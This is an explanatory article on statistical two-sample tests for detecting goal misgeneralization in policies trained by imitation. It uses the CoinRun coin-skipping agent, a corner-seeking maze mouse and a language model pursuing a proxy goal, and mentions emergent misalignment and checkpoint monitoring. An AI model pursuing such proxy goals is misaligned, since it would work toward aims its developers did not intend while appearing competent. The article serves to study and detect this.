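# Comparing a trained policy with its demonstrations: statistical tests as a warning of goal misgeneralization

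## What is compared with what, and why?

Developers of driving systems, robots and language models use imitation learning, which trains a machine on recorded examples of an expert doing a task. The machine can reproduce the examples and still have learned a different aim from the expert's, if both aims lead to the same behavior in the recorded situations. The difference then shows only when the situation changes. Two-sample tests are standard statistical procedures for deciding whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. If such a test could distinguish the machine's behavior from the expert's, the result might serve as a warning of the wrong aim before anyone relies on the machine.

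### Policies and demonstrations

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability for each possible action in each situation. The notation π(a|s) means the probability of action a in situation s, and π(·|s) means the whole distribution of actions in s. For a robot, s might be a camera image and a might be a motor command. For a language model, s is a prompt and a is a response.

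The expert also has a policy, π_E(a|s), but nobody can write it down. Developers instead have demonstrations, which are recorded pairs of a situation and the action the expert took in it. The situations follow some distribution d(s) that depends on where the expert was working, and each recorded action is a single draw from π_E(·|s).

Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation, fits one policy to the other. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as minimizing a divergence between the two action distributions, averaged over the expert's situations:

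E_{s∼d} [ Σ_a π_E(a|s) · log( π_E(a|s) / π(a|s) ) ]

The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when π gives little probability to actions that the expert often takes. Part of it does not depend on π, so minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs, which requires only the recordings. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines supervised fine-tuning, a common way of adapting a language model, as behavior cloning on prompts and expert responses, so it has the same form.

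The average runs over d, so a situation that d never produces has no influence on the fit. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out more generally that training data determine behavior only on a narrow slice of inputs, and that infinitely many functions match the data there and diverge elsewhere. A policy can end up outside that slice because the world changes or because its own actions affect which situation comes next.

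### Competent at the wrong thing

In unfamiliar situations, a policy may act incompetently, such as by getting stuck, crashing or moving at random, which is called a capability failure. In goal misgeneralization, the policy stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in one agent. In a simulated world full of obstacles, the agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully around the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly. By their definition, a policy has a goal if its behavior achieves that goal well, whether or not anything inside the network represents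 it.

The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so an agent gains little by memorizing a few sequences of moves. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right end, next to a wall. The agent learned to get there reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently to the right end, generally going straight past the coin.

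Getting the coin and going right required the same play in every training level. Going right is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that requires nearly the same behavior as the intended one in the training situations.

A success rate alone would have hidden much of this, because a player who runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage plausibly reflects skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A replication by Shah and colleagues supports this explanation, because their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible.

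Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall that had always stood beside the coin. Both proxies fit the training behavior equally well, so telling them apart required a specially built situation. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept moving right.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent run past it far less often, and more randomization reduced this further.

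### A stand-in for the expert

The CoinRun agent learned from reward by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and never saw a demonstration, so comparing it with demonstrations requires an expert to provide them. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) produced such an expert by training a second agent on levels with moved coins. This is convenient but imperfect, because the second agent may have its own habits of jumping and dodging, which a test would also detect.

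Their experiment also gives a reason to use an outside reference. They let the original agent ask the expert for help whenever its action probabilities showed uncertainty. It asked most often at the far right wall, when it had already missed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin at all. If so, no measure of the agent's own uncertainty could flag the moment when it goes wrong, but the expert's action at that moment could.

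### The same failure without reward

Goal misgeneralization can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. In each, a computer evaluates an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and asks the user for their values before it answers. The model behaved correctly on new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had told it. The proxy goal of asking at least one question before answering fits all ten dialogues.

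A toy example in the same paper comes closer to imitation. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by searching for weights on cost, stops and night travel that explain her past choices. In both recorded bookings she took the only nonstop flight on the list, which happened to involve night travel. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain both bookings just as well. An assistant with those weights matches the demonstrations perfectly, but it favors expensive night flights and picks the flight Alice would like least from the next list.

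### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

The problem is easier to calculate in a maze like the one in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), where a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. The mouse in the paper learned from reward, but suppose it learns instead from a demonstrator who always goes to the cheese. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

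An input is distinguishing if the intended goal and the proxy goal require different actions, as in a maze with the cheese away from the corner. The distinguishing share, δ, is the fraction of inputs in a given set that are distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write α for this share and define distinguishing mazes by the reward that a proxy-seeking policy could lose in them. We use the difference in actions instead because we are comparing behavior. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each maze as one input and the mouse's whole route as one action, and we ignore the occasional maze where the route to the corner passes over the cheese anyway.

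In 1,000 demonstrations with δ = 0.01, the demonstrator goes to the corner about 990 times, because the cheese is there, and somewhere else about 10 times. A mouse that always runs to the corner agrees with the demonstrator 99% of the time. Behavior cloning penalizes the other 1% only lightly. A policy that gives the demonstrator's route a probability of only 0.1 in those ten mazes, and matches the demonstrator perfectly in the rest, has an average divergence of 0.01 × log 10, or about 0.023. Training that stops slightly short of the optimum could leave such a policy in place.

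The share of distinguishing inputs needed to train the proxy away varies from task to task, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, under standard training on a fixed mix of mazes, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least around 10% of the mazes. In a variant where the proxy was a dish that the cheese usually lay on, 1% was enough. They also prove that a policy pursuing only the proxy goal can score close to the maximum in training when distinguishing inputs are rare enough.

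### The hypothesis under test

The proposal is to compare π with π_E directly. The tester chooses a set of inputs S and takes as the null hypothesis, the statement that the data may refute,

H₀: π(·|s) = π_E(·|s) for every s in S.

The tester then collects actions from the policy and the expert on inputs from S and calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if H₀ were true. If that probability is below the significance level, usually 0.05, the tester rejects H₀ and takes this as a warning that the policy may have learned a different goal. A developer can run the policy on the same input as often as needed, but the expert has usually acted only once in each recorded situation.

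H₀ concerns the actions each policy takes in a given situation. If the mouse meets more mazes with moved cheese than the demonstrator did, the two collections of routes will differ even when the policies are identical and H₀ is true. Because H₀ doesn't refer to goals, it is false for a clumsy mouse that bumps into walls as well as for one that seeks the corner. This is why Langosco and colleagues add a separate measure of whether behavior looks goal-directed at all.

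Whether H₀ is true of the corner-seeking mouse depends on S. If S contains only mazes with the cheese in the corner, H₀ is true, and the test will reject it no more than 5% of the time, however much data we collect. H₀ is false in every maze if S contains only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Familiar inputs, which are drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrations, fall between these two cases because the mouse differs from the demonstrations in a share δ of them.

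The researchers who found the failures in CoinRun and the mazes moved the coin or the cheese and recorded where the agent went or how much reward it earned, rather than running tests of this kind. Their approach worked because they already suspected which proxy the agent had learned. A test of H₀ has the advantage of not requiring such a suspicion, because any difference in behavior counts, whatever the proxy. But the tester still has to choose S, and a tester with no idea of the proxy may well choose a set that contains hardly any distinguishing inputs.

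### Two meanings of "early"

A warning can be early because it comes before deployment. In this case, the tester compares the policy with the expert after training has ended but before anyone depends on it. A warning can also come early in training, when the tester examines checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished policy) in the hope of catching a wrong goal while it is still easy to correct. UK AISI lists as an open question whether models learn most of their goal-like representations in critical periods of training.

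Some evidence suggests that the first stages of training matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find one object in a maze and then, in most cases, retrained them to find another. When offered pairs of objects, the retrained agents still preferred features of the first object, even where the second training object lacked them.

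A clean test result early in training is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because behavior can change late and quickly. In the small grid world of *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the policy's behavior stays much the same for long periods, with rapid changes between them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports on language models that learned to write insecure code and then began to behave badly on unrelated prompts, an effect known as emergent misalignment. On average, 93% of the task learning came before the bad behavior appeared, so a single test at the first checkpoint would have found no problem in models that later behaved badly.

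The tester must therefore repeat the test, which raises the number of false alarms. That study saved eight checkpoints per run. Eight independent tests at a significance level of 0.05 would raise at least one false alarm in about a third of runs where nothing was wrong. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which uses regression models instead of two-sample tests, suggests that repeated checking can still work fairly well. Over 24 fine-tuning runs on four language models, one of its detectors missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and raised 7 false alarms on 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses came from Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints.

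## How does a two-sample test tell two sets of behavior apart?

To test H₀, the tester computes a test statistic, a single number that tends to be larger the more the two samples of behavior differ. Two samples from the same source also differ a little by chance, so the tester compares the statistic with the null distribution, which describes how often the statistic would take each value if H₀ were true. The p-value is the share of this distribution at or above the observed statistic, and the tester compares it with the significance level.

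The tester can make two kinds of error, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab explain in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). Rejecting a true H₀ is a false alarm, and the significance level limits its probability. Failing to reject a false H₀ is a miss. The power of a test is the probability of detecting a real difference, or one minus the probability of a miss. The tester sets the significance level in advance but can't set the power in the same way, because power depends on the size of the difference, the amount of data and the choice of statistic.

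For example, the mouse can only go left or right at one junction in its maze. In 50 independent recordings, the demonstrator went left 40 times and right 10 times. In 50 runs at the same junction, the policy went left 25 times and right 25 times.

### Shuffling the labels

If the demonstrator and the policy choose in the same way, it makes no difference which of them made which choice. The tester can therefore pool all 100 choices, 65 lefts and 35 rights, and deal them at random into a "demonstrator" group and a "policy" group of 50 each. Computing the statistic for these new groups gives one value from the null distribution, and repeating the shuffle many times gives a good picture of the rest. This is a permutation test, and its p-value is

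p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that this p-value is valid for any statistic, meaning that if H₀ is true, p is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Under H₀ the real labeling is one of many equally likely labelings, so its statistic has at most a 5% chance of ranking among the top 5%. Statisticians call the test exact because this argument needs neither a large sample nor a bell-shaped distribution.

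The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real labeling as one of the shuffles. Many programs leave out the 1. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), this makes p-values too small by about one divided by the number of shuffles and often raises the rate of false alarms.

At the junction, there are about 10²⁹ ways to form the two groups. In the real data, 40 of the 65 lefts belong to the demonstrator. Only 0.3% of the possible groupings put 40 or more lefts in either group, so the p-value is about 0.003 and the tester rejects H₀. A tester who runs 999 shuffles will typically find about three splits at least this uneven and report a p-value of 0.004. A split of 38 to 27 would have been just uneven enough to reject H₀, with a p-value of 0.035.

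In the same example, if the true rates of going left are 80% and 50%, the test's power (its chance of rejecting H₀) is about 85% with 50 runs of each, but only about 40% with 20 runs of each.

Shuffling is valid only if the observations are exchangeable under H₀, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Individual frames from different car journeys aren't exchangeable, because neighboring frames in a journey look alike. A tester would have to shuffle whole journeys rather than single frames.

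### Maximum mean discrepancy

Counting lefts is enough when there are two actions. For steering angles, routes or sentences, the tester needs a more general statistic. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that relies on a kernel. A kernel is a function k(a, b) that scores how similar two observations are. If x and x′ are independent draws from the demonstrator's distribution P, and y and y′ are independent draws from the policy's distribution Q, then

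MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the third contains the average similarity between the two samples. If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the terms cancel out.

The simplest kernel equals 1 if two actions are identical and 0 otherwise. Two of the demonstrator's choices at the junction match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability is 0.5 for two of the policy's choices, and also 0.5 for one choice from each. Squared MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. With this kernel, squared MMD always equals the sum of the squared differences in frequency, here 0.3² + 0.3². To judge whether 0.18 is evidence of a difference, the tester must compare it with the values from shuffled labels, which again gives a p-value of 0.003.

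The name "maximum mean discrepancy" (MMD) comes from an equivalent definition. Suppose a function assigns a number to every action, and we compare its average over the demonstrator's actions with its average over the policy's. MMD is the largest difference that any function in a certain class can produce, and the kernel determines the class. The function that produces this difference, called the witness function, is high where the demonstrator's actions are more common and low where the policy's are, so it helps a tester find where the two differ.

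A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/γ²), is characteristic for vectors of numbers such as motor commands. Its width γ determines how close two vectors must be to count as similar. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not characteristic, because it can't distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance when one has heavier tails. A policy that usually steers more steadily than the human driver but occasionally swerves hard could differ from the driver in this way.

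The identical-or-not kernel is characteristic for any finite set of actions. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare two language models' choices among equivalent software tools, shuffling the labels separately within each prompt. Because the statistic is a sum over prompts, you can also see which prompts contributed most to a rejection.

A characteristic kernel guarantees detection only with enough data. Two long responses from a language model are almost never identical, so in a small sample the identical-or-not kernel may find no matches, either within each source or between them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which checks whether an online service runs the language model it advertises, got better results with a kernel that counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. That kernel isn't characteristic, but it gives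 partial credit for similarity. A kernel that is too coarse can miss real differences. If the tester compares only the lengths of the mouse's routes, MMD will be zero for a mouse that runs just as far to the wrong place.

### Energy distance

Energy distance replaces similarities with distances. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, study it alongside MMD. It equals

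2·E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

and is large when actions from different sources are further apart than actions from the same source. If left and right are a distance of 1 apart, the junction gives 2 × 0.50 − 0.32 − 0.50 = 0.18, exactly the squared MMD. This is no coincidence, since the distance here is one minus the kernel, and there is a nearly one-to-one correspondence between suitable kernels and suitable distances in general.

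A test that uses ordinary straight-line distance doesn't require choosing a width. A test that uses a Gaussian kernel does, and the usual choice is the median distance between all pairs of observations. Ramdas and colleagues prove that, when two distributions differ in their means, both tests have the same power in large samples under fairly general conditions. They are also as powerful as tests designed only to detect differences in means, and setting the width above the median doesn't change the Gaussian test's power. But both tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows, and the proof doesn't cover policies that differ from the demonstrator in other ways, such as in how variable their actions are.

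### Training a classifier to find the difference

A tester who doesn't know which features of the behavior matter can train a classifier to find them. In the procedure of Lopez-Paz and Oquab, the tester labels each demonstrator action 0 and each policy action 1, mixes them, and sets some aside. The classifier is trained on the rest to predict the labels, and the statistic is its accuracy on the examples set aside. If H₀ is true, no classifier can do better than guessing, so the number of correct answers is distributed like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With 100 held-out examples, 59 correct answers are enough to reject H₀ at 0.05. The test is valid for any classifier, as *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) notes, so a poor classifier makes the test less powerful but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

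If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and there are n held-out examples, the power at a significance level of 0.05 is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best a classifier can do at the junction is to attribute every left to the demonstrator and every right to the policy. This is correct 80% of the time for the demonstrator and 50% for the policy, so ε is 0.15. If half of the 100 choices go to training, n is 50 and the power is about 69%. The permutation test, which uses all 100, has about 85%.

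*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) concludes that this loss of data makes classifier tests unsuitable for small data sets. It also points out that accuracy is a coarse measure, because a guess made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%.

In return, the result is easy to interpret. Most people understand an accuracy of 65% more easily than a squared MMD of 0.18, and the individual predictions show where the samples differ. A tester could look at the runs that the classifier most confidently attributes to the policy and check whether they share a feature, such as cheese placed away from the corner.

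### Differences that each test can miss

Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared several tests on samples from a normal distribution and a Student's t-distribution, scaled to have the same mean and variance. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which compares average ranks, did worst because the average ranks are the same. The Kuiper test, which works only on one-dimensional data, did best, closely followed by a neural-network classifier and a kernel test. In another experiment, which compared conference papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning, the classifier test had a power of 1.00 and MMD, a kernel test, had a power of 0.91. Both detected the difference between two groups of facial expressions almost every time. A learned classifier therefore has an advantage when a standard kernel doesn't fit the data well, but not on all data.

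MMD with the identical-or-not kernel gives little weight to rare actions because it squares the differences in frequency. If the demonstrator never turns back at a junction and the policy does so in 2% of runs, turning back adds only 0.0004 to the statistic. Pearson's chi-squared statistic divides each squared difference by the expected frequency, so rare actions count for more. Gretton and colleagues cite a proof that the chi-squared test is optimal for comparing a sample with a known distribution over finitely many outcomes. A classifier may do no better than MMD here, because the training half may contain only one or two rare actions to learn from.

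No test can guarantee a particular power at a fixed sample size without some assumption about how the two distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues show this with an example that is easy to adapt to policies. Suppose a policy stores m² of the demonstrator's past routes and picks one at random each time. More than half the time, a sample of m routes from this policy will contain no repeats, and such a sample is statistically the same as m new routes from the demonstrator. Yet the policy's distribution may be very different from the demonstrator's, because the policy can only produce routes it has stored.

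### Betting against the null hypothesis

All these tests fix the sample size in advance, so a tester who repeats them at every checkpoint accumulates false alarms. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) describes a sequential test, which the tester may check after every observation.

An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two sources differ. Before each round, the bettor chooses a function g, which assigns every action a number between −½ and ½, and a stake λ between −1 and 1. The tester then reveals one action x from the demonstrator and one action y from the policy, and multiplies the bettor's wealth by

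1 + λ·(g(x) − g(y))

If H₀ is true, g(x) and g(y) have the same average, so the expected multiplier is 1 whatever the bettor chooses. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. At a significance level of 0.05, the tester rejects H₀ when the wealth reaches 20. Because this limit applies to the whole sequence, the tester can check the wealth after every bet and the probability of a false rejection still won't exceed α.

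Suppose the bettor at the junction sets g to ½ for left and −½ for right, with a stake of 0.6. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.6 when the demonstrator goes left and the policy right, and by 0.4 in the reverse case. It stays the same when they agree. If the true rates of going left are 80% for the demonstrator and 50% for the policy, the favorable case occurs in 40% of rounds and the unfavorable one in 10%. The wealth typically grows by about 10% per round and reaches 20 after a little over 30 rounds. A real bettor doesn't know the rates and has to learn g and λ from earlier rounds, which takes longer. In the MMD version of the test, g is a running estimate of the witness function. The test ends sooner when the difference is larger, so the tester doesn't have to guess a sample size beforehand.

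The bettor's wealth can carry over from one checkpoint to the next. A permutation test on the pooled data would be invalid, because observations aren't exchangeable if the policy changes between checkpoints. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the betting test still limits false alarms in this case.

Using this test to monitor training raises three practical problems. An unfinished policy differs from the demonstrator because it hasn't learned the task yet, so the betting should start only once the policy imitates well. The bettor must also choose g and λ before seeing the next pair, so each round requires a new demonstration, and reusing the same recordings at every checkpoint would break the guarantee. Finally, a bettor who has learned from many uneventful rounds to stake almost nothing will probably react slowly if the policy's behavior changes late in training.

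### Allowing for small differences

No policy copies its demonstrator perfectly. Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that a test of exact equality will therefore always reject if the sample is large enough. If the demonstrator goes left in 80% of runs and the policy in 79%, a test on 100,000 runs of each will almost certainly detect the difference, even though it is too small to matter.

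The solution is a tolerance θ, the size of difference that the test should ignore. The null hypothesis becomes

H₀: D(P, Q) ≤ θ

where D is a distance such as MMD. The tester could base θ on how much experts differ from one another. If two experts' rates of going left differ by 10 percentage points, the MMD between them is √0.02, or about 0.14. The observed MMD at the junction is √0.18, or about 0.42, three times as large.

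Simply shuffling labels no longer gives a valid p-value, because the two sources may differ even when this H₀ is true. The betting test is easier to adapt. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) divide the multiplier in each round by e^θ. With their choice of distance, the expected multiplier under H₀ is at most 1 + θ before the division. Since 1 + θ is never more than e^θ, the bettor still can't expect to gain. In one experiment, they set the tolerance to the distance between a language model and the same model with different sampling settings.

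Failing to reject H₀, with or without a tolerance, doesn't prove similarity, since there may have been too little data to detect a difference. A developer who wants positive evidence that a policy matches its demonstrator needs an equivalence test, which reverses the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is D(P, Q) ≥ θ, and rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller than θ. Liu and Gandy compare two ways of doing this with MMD. One uses a normal approximation and can produce too many false findings of equivalence when the sample or θ is small. The other resamples the data, which controls this error better but has less power.

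A tolerance can also hide the difference that matters. In the maze with δ = 0.01, the demonstrator goes to the corner 99% of the time, and the corner-seeking mouse always does. With a kernel that checks only whether two routes both end in the corner or both end elsewhere, the MMD between the demonstrator and the mouse is about 0.014, a tenth of the 0.14 between the two experts at the junction. A tester who used the experts' difference as the tolerance would not flag the mouse.

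## How can actions be compared given the same situation?

H₀ is true if the policy and the demonstrator act the same way whenever they face the same situation. But their records often come from different situations. If a driver recorded the demonstrations in summer and the policy's logs are from winter, the tests described so far can reject H₀ only because of the snow.

### Same behavior, different mazes

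Suppose the mouse and its demonstrator both always run to the cheese, so H₀ is true. The cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the demonstrator's 500 mazes and in 20% of the mouse's 500 mazes. The demonstrator therefore runs somewhere other than the corner about 5 times and the mouse about 100 times. A two-sample test on the routes will almost certainly reject H₀.

Adding the situation to each record doesn't isolate differences in how actions are chosen. The probability of a pair (s, a) is d(s)·π(a|s), where d(s) is the probability of situation s and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in that situation. An ordinary test on pairs is sensitive to a change in either factor. Zhu and Zhao (2026), in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, warn that such a test may reject only because the inputs are distributed differently. Leaving the situation out can also hide a difference.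 If half of all traffic lights are red and half are green, a driver who stops at every red light and a policy that stops at every green one both stop half the time.

A conditional two-sample test compares only the factor π(a|s). Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, give a null hypothesis that amounts to

H₀: π(·|s) = π_E(·|s) for almost every s

where "almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. They also require the two sources to have the same support, meaning that any set of situations with a positive probability for one source has a positive probability for the other. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, explain why. If one source never meets a situation, we can define its behavior there however we like, so the comparison becomes trivial.

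This requirement limits how well conditional tests can detect goal misgeneralization. If the cheese was in the corner in every demonstration, mazes with the cheese elsewhere lie outside the shared support, so no conditional test can use them.

### A limit on every test

Even with shared support, tests face a serious limit when situations and actions vary continuously, as distances and steering angles do. For two independent sets of such records, Lee and colleagues prove that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α for every pair of sources that satisfies H₀, its power is at most α against every pair that doesn't. At a significance level of 0.05, rejecting H₀ at random 5% of the time, without looking at the data, would work just as well.

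To see why, suppose a situation consists only of the distance to the car ahead, measured to unlimited precision. If the demonstrator brakes gently and the policy brakes hard, H₀ is false. Now suppose instead that both brake gently when the hundredth decimal digit of the distance is even and hard when it is odd, and that this digit is nearly always even in the demonstrator's data and odd in the policy's. H₀ is then true, since both would brake the same way at exactly the same distance. Yet the records look practically the same as before, with the demonstrator braking gently and the policy braking hard.

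A test that usually rejects H₀ in the first world will usually reject it in the second, where rejection is a false alarm. A tester could check the hundredth digit, but the rule might depend on the thousandth. For any test, there is a digit so far along that making the rule depend on it barely changes how often the test rejects. Limiting false alarms to 5% in all such worlds therefore limits power to 5% as well.

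Lee and colleagues prove the theorem differently, by showing that any conditional two-sample test can be turned into a test of conditional independence. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters had already proved the same limit for conditional independence tests in 2020.

The theorem doesn't apply when situations repeat exactly. If the demonstrator and the policy each passed the same junction 50 times, the tester can compare their choices there directly. When situations are continuous, the tester can't rule out from the data alone that a driver's actions depend on the hundredth decimal digit of some measurement, though no real driver acts that way. The tester therefore has to add an assumption, usually that similar situations lead to similar actions. Prompts to a language model aren't continuous, so the theorem doesn't formally cover them, but a tester whose prompts never repeat has much the same problem.

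### Asking the policy directly

The theorem assumes that each source comes with its own situations. A developer who still has the policy can avoid this by running it on the demonstrator's situations. For each demonstration held out of training, the developer takes the situation s and the demonstrated action a, then draws an action b from π(·|s). Both actions then belong to exactly the same situation.

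If H₀ is true, a and b are independent draws from the same distribution, so the pairs (a, b) and (b, a) are equally likely. The tester can therefore run a permutation test that randomly swaps the labels within each pair instead of shuffling labels across all pairs. This test is exact for any number of independent pairs and requires no assumption about how behavior varies between situations.

For example, suppose a demonstrator chose between left and right at the start of 100 held-out mazes and went left in 50. The policy, run once in each maze, made the same choice in 90 and went left in the other 10, where the demonstrator had gone right. Swapping two identical actions changes nothing, so only those 10 mazes matter. Of the 1,024 ways to swap or not swap the actions in them, only two give a difference in the number of lefts as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/1,024, or about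 0.002. Ignoring the pairs and comparing 50 lefts with 60 would give a p-value of about 0.2. Pairing removes the variation between mazes, which otherwise hides the difference between the policy and the demonstrator.

### Combining pairs from similar situations

Comparing how often the policy and the demonstrator go left misses disagreements that cancel out. Suppose the policy wrongly goes left in five mazes with a blue door and wrongly goes right in five mazes with a red door. The policy and the demonstrator then go left equally often. Counting disagreements isn't conclusive either, because a demonstrator who chooses at random will sometimes disagree with a perfect copy. If both go left 80% of the time, two independent choices differ in 32% of cases. In the door example, the evidence of a real difference is that the disagreements all have the same direction within each kind of maze.

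Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, designed a statistic that picks up such patterns. It estimates the squared MMD between the two action distributions in each situation, averaged over situations. Ordinary MMD needs the similarity between two of the demonstrator's actions, but the demonstrator has acted only once in each situation. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore compare each pair of actions (a, b) with the pair (a′, b′) from a similar situation:

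h = k(a, a′) + k(b, b′) − k(a, b′) − k(b, a′)

They compute h for each situation and its nearest neighbors and take the average.

With the identical-or-not kernel, h is 0 if the two sources agree in either situation. It is 2 if they disagree in the same direction in both situations, and −2 if they disagree in opposite directions. In the example with doors, suppose each of the ten mazes has the other four mazes with the same error as its nearest neighbors. Then every nonzero value of h is 2. Only 4 of the 1,024 swaps give a statistic this large, so the p-value is about 0.004. The count of lefts gives a p-value of 1.

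Swapping the labels in one pair changes h to −h, so the average of h under H₀ is zero even if the neighboring situations are not alike. Poorly matched neighbors can make the test miss a real difference, but they don't cause false alarms. A tester working with camera images should still choose the similarity measure carefully, because two images with nearly the same pixels may show the cheese in different places.

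Chatterjee and colleagues don't use swaps. One version of their test divides the statistic by its estimated standard deviation and compares the result with a normal distribution. This is fast but approximate. Their proof requires the number of neighbors to grow more slowly than n^(1/44), which in practice means using a small fixed number.

The other version of the test is exact and suits a policy that can be run repeatedly. In each situation, the tester draws M + 1 actions from the policy and sets one aside as a reference. Comparing the reference with each of the other M actions gives M values of the statistic for pairs of actions from the same policy. The tester then compares the reference with the demonstrated action. If H₀ is true, the resulting value is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1 values. At a significance level of 0.05, 20 comparison draws are enough for the power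 to approach 1 as the number of situations grows.

Chatterjee and colleagues applied their tests to image classifiers, wind turbines and emulators, which are fast models trained to imitate slow scientific simulators. An emulator is similar to a cloned policy, since each should produce the same distribution of outputs as its original for every input.

### Ranking one demonstration among many draws

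A developer can run the policy hundreds of times in a situation where the demonstrator acted once. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) audits an online language model with similarly uneven samples, comparing one response per prompt from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model. The same method can test a policy by comparing the demonstrated action in each situation with many actions from the policy.

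The tester gives every action a score, such as its log-probability under the policy, and finds the rank of the demonstrated action among the policy's m draws. A formula from Hu and Lei turns the rank into a number between 0 and 1:

u = (L + ζ·(T + 1)) / (m + 1)

L is the number of draws with a lower score, T is the number with the same score, and ζ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If H₀ is true, the demonstrated action is one more draw from the policy, so u is exactly uniform for any m. Zhu and colleagues divide by m instead of m + 1, which is approximately right and makes little difference with many draws. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, give 100 draws per prompt as typical for this test.

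The tester then collects one value of u from each of n situations, sorts them, and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − u₍ᵢ₎ )²

The test statistic measures how far the sorted u values are from an even spread, and the test rejects if the statistic is large. For example, a mouse might nearly always head for the corner and give the demonstrator's route a probability of only 0.1 when the cheese is elsewhere. In those mazes, about 90% of the mouse's own routes score higher than the demonstrated one, so u falls in roughly the bottom tenth. With enough such mazes, the test detects the excess of low values.

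The choice of score affects the test's power. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores by how well they separated a language model from a compressed version of itself, and the log-rank did best. To calculate it, they rank each word fragment of a response among all the fragments the model could have produced at that point, then average the logarithms of these ranks. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which a developer has for their own policy.

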